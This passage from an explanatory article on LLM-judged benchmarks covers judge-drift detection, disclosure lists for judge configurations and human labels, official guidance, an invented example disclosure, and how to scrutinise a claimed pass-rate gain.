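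The number of anchors mattered even more. After a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, 200 anchors at every fifth item detected the change in all 60 runs on chat answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors at every twentieth item, the change was detected in only 4 of 60 runs on each. Detection typically came about 500 items after the change. The method never attributed this switch to the system, but that is weak evidence, because a more lenient judge doesn't lower scores and the method tests the system only for drops.

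When the verdict is "judge", the system may have changed too. The rule returns only "judge" because the judge's scores are no longer trustworthy. The team then has to rescore recent responses with a judge it has checked.

A benchmark that runs a few times a year can use a simpler version. Before testing each new system, evaluators rerun the judge on the whole anchor set and compare the verdicts with the saved ones. If rerunning an unchanged judge usually changes about 8 of 200 verdicts and this run changes 25, something in the judge configuration has changed. Evaluators should find the cause before they publish a new pass rate, or treat the judge as a replacement and follow the changeover procedure.

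A judge may be less accurate on new responses even if its verdicts on the anchor set haven't changed. If a new system's wrong answers are more persuasive than any in the anchor set, an unchanged judge may pass more of them, and its anchor results won't reveal the problem. Evaluators can detect this only by adjudicating some of the new system's responses, which they can then add to the anchor set for the next comparison.

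## What a published benchmark should report about its labels

A reader who sees only a pass rate can't tell whether it reflects a lenient judge, a new rubric or a better system. Evaluators often have the records that would settle this but tend not to publish them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing, such as the temperature or the maximum response length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with published results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers reported none.

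Some of the missing details may be in the original papers, because part of the collection was copied from leaderboards. But these settings only describe how the tested model ran, which is easier to document than how a judge and several experts labelled its responses.

### The disclosure list

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose 45 questions for documenting a judge, from its intended audience to plans for retiring it. For a pass rate, nine items matter most:

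| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Who or what made each label, with the experts' qualifications | A judge, a single person and a panel of adjudicators make different errors |
| The full judge configuration and the dates of the runs | A change to any part of it can move the pass rate |
| The rubric's version, change log and freeze date | Edits made after seeing the results can favour one system |
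| How evaluators sampled responses for human review, and what the labellers could see | Both affect how accurate the judge appears |
| Human agreement before adjudication | The final labels don't show how many were in dispute |
| The judge's sensitivity and specificity on each system, with the counts | Overall agreement hides the direction of the errors and differences between systems |
| Raw and corrected pass rates, with intervals | The raw rate shows what the judge did, and the corrected rate estimates what experts would do |
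| The number of undecided responses and unreadable verdicts, and how the pass rate counts them | Dropping them can change both the pass rate and the judge's apparent accuracy |
| The responses, verdicts, human labels and written reasons | Other people can check the labels, and rescore the responses when the judge changes |

Chehbouni and colleagues note that some studies identify their judge only as "ChatGPT", which does not specify the judge's configuration. They also ask evaluators to list the other judges and prompts they tried. If a developer tried ten prompts and published the one that gave its model the largest lead, readers could not tell from the configuration alone.

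A benchmark should check the labels used to calculate its pass rate. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) combines several judge decisions into each final label. A final label can be wrong even when most of those decisions are right, so the paper validates the final labels. Two of its six raters were language models, and it reports the judge's agreement with people and with models separately. Otherwise, readers could assume that all six raters were people.

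#### Sampling and blinding

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, shows why the sampling method matters. Its labellers saw the question, the correct answer and the response, but not the judge's verdict. They reviewed 225 answers that the judge had passed and 225 that it had failed, and found 22 wrong passes and 9 wrong fails. If these answers were a random sample, the counts would give a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.91. But the researchers chose the even split, and readers can account for it only because the paper discloses it. For example, if the judge had passed only 20% of all answers, weighting the counts to match that rate would give a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98.

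*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) has open records but a weaker review. Its audit covered a random 20% of the scored results (272 items) and confirmed 96% of the judges' verdicts. The paper gives the random seed, so others can repeat the draw, and releases the full results sheet. It also states that the judges' errors were on the strict side. But the reviewer appears to have seen the recorded verdict when checking each item, which may have inflated the agreement.

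The size of the human-checked sample limits what evaluators can claim from it. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) states that its 200 human-checked responses are too few to estimate the judge's accuracy in individual categories. The paper also used a second automatic scoring method, and it treats agreement between the two methods as supporting evidence, not as a substitute for human labels.

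#### Disagreements and missing verdicts

*HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests people and AI agents working together, plans two independent labels for each of 600 items, with a third reviewer to settle disagreements. Publishing all 1,200 initial labels would let readers calculate the agreement and see which items were contested. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting how often the adjudicator intervened and where criteria conflicted. If most interventions concern one criterion, the rubric may be flawed.

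Missing verdicts can change which judge looks better. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, GPT-5.5 gave a valid verdict on 99.5% of 21,600 responses and Claude Opus 4.7 on 95.5%. Three people labelled 1,000 of the responses. Claude agreed with their majority on 91.5% of its 973 valid cases, and GPT-5.5 on 90.8% of its 997. Counting missing verdicts as disagreements lowers these rates to about 89.0% for Claude and 90.5% for GPT-5.5, which puts GPT-5.5 ahead.

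### When the data are private or hazardous

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to withhold responses, but those reasons don't apply to the judge's name or error rates. Developers could train on published test questions, medical conversations may identify patients, and a correct answer about making a pathogen is dangerous in itself.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, sensibly lets developers redact sensitive details from the example prompt but still requires them to name the judge model, describe any modifications and state whether they validated it against human graders. If they did, they must report the number and qualifications of the graders and the level of agreement. If they didn't, they must explain why.

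Evaluators can usually also publish a table of the labels without any of the items' text. Each row needs only a random item number, the system, a broad category, the judge's verdict, each rater's first label and the final label. Readers can use the table to recalculate the pass rates, the agreement and the judge's errors. Written reasons are riskier because they may quote the response, so evaluators can replace them with types such as "missing warning" or "wrong dose".

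The table doesn't show whether the labels are right. To check them, an outside expert with secure access can relabel a random sample and publish the resulting counts. Evaluators can also publish a cryptographic hash of the frozen files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, so that the expert can confirm the files are the ones used for the published result.

Outside bodies can also hold the test data. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is setting up a voluntary programme that will grade models on exclusive data. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also prevents readers from inspecting the questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the first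 version has few datasets.

### What official guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also advises them to report uncertainty, document changes to the rubric, number each version of the evaluation and keep the judge's logs. This advice appears in the network's July 2026 document, its first best-practice guidance according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

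The document is advisory and recommends less than the list above. It doesn't specify the size of the human sample or the required accuracy, and evaluators could satisfy it with one overall agreement figure from one labeller per response. Using several judges, measuring agreement between raters and applying prediction-powered inference are only options to consider. Evaluators should keep logs but don't have to publish them. The document also doesn't cover the interpretation of results, which is where an uncorrected pass rate causes most of its harm.

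NIST's more general document, NIST AI 800-2, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft for voluntary use. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until March 31, but no final version seems to have followed by early December. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24, NIST asks for comments on another draft, about uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

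The network's document builds on AI 800-2 and refers readers to it for more detail on scoring, including scoring by judges. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations asked for stronger rules in high-stakes fields, including human review alongside automated benchmarks and a documented plan for replacing a judge model. When NFHA tested how language models recommend houses to buyers, manual checks of the raw data found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

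A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), is final. It separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The second has a wider interval because it includes the chance variation in which questions the benchmark contains. As NIST's *New Report* explains, two models can differ significantly by the first measure but not by the second, so a publication should state which one it reports. The report's three example benchmarks have fixed answers, so its intervals don't cover a judge's errors on open-ended work, and evaluators have to add that uncertainty themselves.

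STREAM comes closest to the full list, but it requires only a summary measure of agreement with human graders. For a pass rate, the better rule is in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for making web pages more visible in AI answers, which recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and the patterns of disagreement.

### The cost objection

Asking for more could make evaluation too expensive. At the earlier estimate of $50 per adjudicated label, 200 labels cost $10,000 for one system and $400,000 for a leaderboard of 40. The international network leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first. Reuel and colleagues also point out that manual reporting forms duplicate work and that few people have adopted them in the past.

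The objection is a strong argument against adjudicating every system, but it hardly applies to most of the list. Evaluation software can automatically save and export the judge configuration, rubric history, unreadable verdicts and raw pass rate. Releasing the responses costs little and lets someone else pay for the labels later.

A small team can therefore publish all the records and spend its labelling budget on the one or two systems behind its main claim. About 100 labels on each would show whether the judge is badly wrong, though not whether a 3-point lead is real. If the team can't afford any human labels, it can still publish the result as "the share of responses that this judge passed", but it has no evidence that this is the share of acceptable responses.

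### A model disclosure

The full list fits in one long paragraph. This one is for an invented benchmark of medication questions called Apothecary:

> Apothecary 2.1 measures how often a system gives an acceptable response to 1,000 medication questions. The judge was the snapshot judge-x-2026-08-14 at temperature 0. The repository contains its prompt, examples and parser, the other two prompts we tried, and rubric 2.1 with its change log. We froze the rubric on September 1, before scoring any system. The judge passed 65.0% of system A's responses (95% interval 62–68%) and 72.5% of system B's (70–75%). It gave no readable verdict on six of A's responses and four of B's after three attempts, and we counted these as fails. Two pharmacists independently labelled a random 200 responses from each system, without seeing the system's name or the judge's verdict. They agreed on 84% of the 400 (kappa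 0.65). A third pharmacist reviewed the other 64 and settled all but eight, four from each system, which we also counted as fails. None of the three has ties to either developer. The pharmacists passed 120 of A's 200 responses and 140 of B's. The judge's sensitivity was 0.95 on A (114 of 120) and 0.94 on B (131 of 140), and its specificity was 0.80 (64 of 80) and 0.77 (46 of 60). Correcting the judge's pass rates with PPI++ gives 60% for A (55–65%) and 70% for B (65–75%). Counting the undecided responses as passes would add about 2 points to each. We release all responses, verdicts, labels and reasons. Version 1 used a different judge, so its pass rates are not comparable.

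The paragraph shows that B is probably better but that the size of its lead is uncertain, since the corrected lead is 10 points with an interval of roughly 3 to 17. A reader who distrusts PPI++ can use the counts to try another method.

### Reading a claim: "65%, up from 61%"

Suppose a developer announces, "Our new model passes 65%, up from 61%," without naming the judge. The questions below start with the easiest to answer from existing records.

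1. Did the same judge configuration and rubric label both models' responses? If not, the claim fails until the developer rescores them together. In *BenGER*, a new judge lowered one system's pass rate from 94% to 6%.

2. How many tasks were there, and did both models answer the same ones? With 1,000 different tasks for each model, the margin of error on the 4-point gain is about 4.2 points, so chance could explain it. Now suppose both models answered the same 1,000 tasks. The new one passed 120 that the old one failed, and failed 80 that the old one passed. The margin is then about 2.8 points and the gain survives. With the same proportions on only 300 tasks, the margin would be 5 points and the claim would fail.

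3. How did the developer count missing verdicts? Suppose 6% of the old model's verdicts were unreadable and counted as fails, while all the new model's were readable. The old model then passed 61 of every 94 responses with a readable verdict, which is also 65%. The whole gain could come from formatting.

4. Did the developer choose the judge or edit the rubric after seeing the results, or use the judge's verdicts to train the new model? A yes to any of these means that the new model may only be better at satisfying this judge. The claim then needs blind human labels to support it.

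5. How often does the judge err on each model? Suppose its sensitivity is 0.95 on both and its specificity on the old model is 0.80. The old model's true pass rate is then about 55%. If the judge's specificity on the new model is only 0.71, perhaps because the new model's mistakes are more persuasive, it would report 65% without any real improvement. Adjudicated labels that show such a drop would sink the claim.

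If the developer has no human labels, the fifth question can't be answered, and the announcement shows only that this judge passed more of the new model's responses. The answers can also show that the true gain is larger than the reported one. For example, if the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 on both models, the 4-point gain corresponds to a true gain of about 5.3 points.

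### After publication

Publishing the labels invites people to dispute them, and this can make a pass rate less accurate even if every correction is right. Suppose adjudicators labelled 1,000 responses from one system, wrongly failing 20 and wrongly passing 20, so the errors cancel out in the pass rate. The system's developer has a strong reason to look for the wrong fails but no reason to report the wrong passes. If the developer finds all 20 wrong fails and the evaluators correct them, the pass rate will be 2 percentage points too high.

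Evaluators can limit this bias by accepting disputes from anyone, including rival developers, and by rechecking some labels nobody disputed. They should mix the disputed responses with a random sample of the same system's passes and fails, then send them to adjudicators who don't know which are which. If the random sample contains many label errors, evaluators need a wider review before changing the pass rate. When a dispute leads to a new ruling on the rubric, they have to apply that ruling to every system's responses.

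Evaluators who correct a label should keep the old one in the release, along with the new label, the date and the reason, so that readers can reproduce earlier results. Changing a human label usually requires no new judge calls, because evaluators can recalculate the judge's error rates and all the corrected pass rates from stored verdicts. Publishing corrections in batches, for instance every three months, keeps scores from changing every week. However, evaluators should immediately announce any error serious enough to reverse a main finding.

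Each batch needs a new release number. The international network suggests a scheme in which the first number marks a major change in design, the second an addition or adjustment, and the third a bug fix. Every release should include recalculated results, because even a bug fix can change a pass rate a lot if the bug was in the code that reads verdicts. A new judge requires a new first number and the anchor-set comparison from the previous section.

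Benchmarks also need a visible status, such as active, replaced or retired. Reuel and colleagues included a status field in their records, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Without a status, someone may keep comparing new models with results from a judge that no longer exists.

Judge versions are most likely to get mixed on leaderboards, because results arrive over months and from different groups. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 51.9% of them, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Differences in judges are only one possible cause, but readers can't identify any of the causes from a single ranked column.

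*Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists FrontierCode 2.0 among its current tests and FrontierCode 1.1 under legacy evaluations. A leaderboard with judged pass rates should likewise keep a separate table for each judge configuration and rank only systems scored under the same one. When the judge changes, the operator should move rescored systems to a new table and leave the rest in the old one.
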